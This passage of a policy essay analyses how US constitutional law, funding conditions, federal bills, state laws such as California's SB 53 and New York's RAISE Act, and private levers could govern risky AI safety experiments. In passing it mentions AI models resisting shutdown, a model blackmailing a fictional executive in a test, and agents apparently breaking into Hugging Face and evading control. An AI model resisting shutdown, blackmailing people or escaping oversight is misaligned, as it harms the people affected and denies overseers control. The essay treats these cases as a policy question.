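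Mark and Scher say that classifying research would be a classic prior restraint. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country. It failed to show this in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 it persuaded a district court to block a magazine article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

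A paper about resistance to shutdown is far less dangerous than a bomb design. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of real harm, but stolen code and credentials hardly amount to irreparable damage to a nation. A court would almost certainly let Betley and colleagues publish their paper on insecure code.

A licensing system has a better chance in court because it does not ban anything outright. Courts generally require such a system to have clear standards, quick decisions and access to judicial review, and they require the government to justify any refusal. The ethics reviews at NeurIPS would have difficulty meeting the requirement for clear standards, because two committees seldom flagged the same papers.

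Courts apply their toughest test to laws that single out speech by subject, and a gentler one to laws that apply regardless of subject. A rule requiring approval for papers on AI self-preservation would face the toughest test, while a rule requiring a sealed network for any agent with hacking tools would not. The network rule would also prevent more accidents. I think this is another good reason to base review on what a system can reach, whatever the topic of the study.

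Constitutional protection also varies with what researchers release. Mark and Scher think it probably covers the algorithms that people write to train models, because engineers read and discuss them. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged export controls on an encryption program he wrote as an academic project. An appeals court treated his source code as expression but did not extend this to the version that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher argue that a model's weights are more like that version, since nobody exchanges ideas by reading billions of numbers. The Bernstein decision does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

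If Mark and Scher are right, Congress could regulate the release of a dangerous model organism more easily than the publication of the paper describing it. Training data would be harder to classify, because the datasets that Ye and colleagues released consist of text that anyone can read, but their main use is to change a model's behaviour.

An experiment itself is mostly conduct, which the government may regulate. The government already requires laboratories to register before they handle the most dangerous pathogens, whoever pays for the work. A similar law for AI agents with live tools would probably survive a legal challenge, but Congress would have to pass it. Mark and Scher expect courts to reject a major licensing scheme created by an agency without clear authority from Congress. They also worry that ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI.

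### Conditions on public money

The government has more freedom to require review when it pays for the research. A scientist who dislikes a condition can refuse the grant, so a rule that every funded project must pass a safety review is much easier to defend than a rule covering all research. The 2026 biology policy relies on this.

Even so, the government's power to attach conditions is limited. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the funded programme. In a closer precedent from 1991, a federal district court rejected a contract term that required Stanford researchers to get the government's approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart device. Conditions on how scientists run an experiment are therefore legally safer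 than conditions on what they publish.

A funding rule would also fail to cover private laboratories, as the biology policy does. A graduate student with a federal grant might wait weeks to run a harmless shutdown test, while a company using its own money could run a much riskier one without waiting.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

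- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

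Approval under the MONITOR Act would come too late to prevent an accident during a test. It is also the kind of licence that Mark and Scher discuss, so it would need their safeguards. The SAFE AI Act would do more for internal research. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have learned of the agents' messages in May, and liability for damage to third parties would apply whether or not the company ever sold the model. But even this draft does not include a general rule that someone must approve each risky experiment beforehand.

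California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, already requires the largest developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their most advanced models, as Pistillo notes. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of those assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as the danger that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it covers include a model evading its developer's control.

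The law also requires developers to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The exception is sensible for research on self-preservation, because a duty to report each time Claude blackmailed a fictional executive would have discouraged Anthropic from running the test. The law is weaker on escapes, because loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it in California would probably depend on whether its agents had used deception.

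New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, resembles the California law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Huxiu reports that Illinois law goes further by naming development as a trigger for regulation, but that the main disclosure duties in state law still depend on deployment. None of these laws requires a university or a small laboratory to submit an experiment for review.

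General laws also apply. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny also relays a report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. A large damages award might make companies more careful than a committee could, but it would come only after somebody had been harmed.

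### Levers that need no statute

Private organisations can impose conditions that a government could not, because the US constitution's free-speech clause restricts only the government. A charity can refuse to pay for a model organism unless the researchers keep its weights private. A journal can decline a paper that includes a dangerous dataset, and a private university can require staff to submit research plans to a committee. Public universities must be more careful because they are part of the government.

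Scientists have also restrained themselves. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues withheld papers that could have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite's suitability wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is probably the best case for voluntary secrecy, but those physicists were a small group with a common enemy. AI researchers are far more numerous, and most of them would need to see a study of shutdown resistance to fix the fault it describes.

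Companies that rent out computing power are better placed to prevent accidents. They could require customers who run agents with hacking tools to describe their safeguards and name someone who can stop the test. Platforms that host models could restrict downloads of model organisms to identified researchers. Neither measure would cover all research. Ye and colleagues searched for their datasets with a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and an AI company with its own data centres doesn't need to rent computing power.

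Developers of commercial models can also control who tests them by suspending the accounts of people who break their terms. I would be wary of making this the main safeguard. Palisade's results embarrassed several of the companies whose models it tested, and a company that could veto such studies would have a motive to block the most useful ones. It is reasonable for a developer's terms to ban attacks on real computers, but not experiments that might make the company look bad.

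Companies' own safety frameworks have the advantage of covering private research. Pistillo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for models that can automate AI research. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. These thresholds concern capability, so a model could become much more inclined to resist shutdown without reaching one. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, but under California's law a large developer that breaks its published framework now risks a fine. If a large developer promised in its framework to get an independent check before any test with live tools, the state could enforce that promise.

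### Who answers to what

The example in the table is an experiment on shutdown resistance with no human subjects. In all four settings, the researchers could begin it today without a government reviewer's approval, unless a funder or contract required that approval.

| Who runs it | EU AI Act | US federal law | State law | Other levers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Exempt if purely scientific; release may end the exemption | Grant conditions; general laws | General laws; AI laws apply only to very large models | Funders, university committees, journals |
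| Company with the most powerful models | Risk duties for models on the market; coverage of testing disputed | General laws; three proposals pending | California: safety framework, internal-use assessments, incident reports | Its own framework, contracts with outside testers |
| Independent researcher | Exempt if purely scientific; release may end the exemption | General laws | General laws | Model companies' terms, computing providers, hosting platforms |
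| Military laboratory | Exempt if exclusively military | Defence Department review, but only for weapons | Little or none for a federal laboratory | Contract terms and advisers, as in DARPA's ASIMOV |
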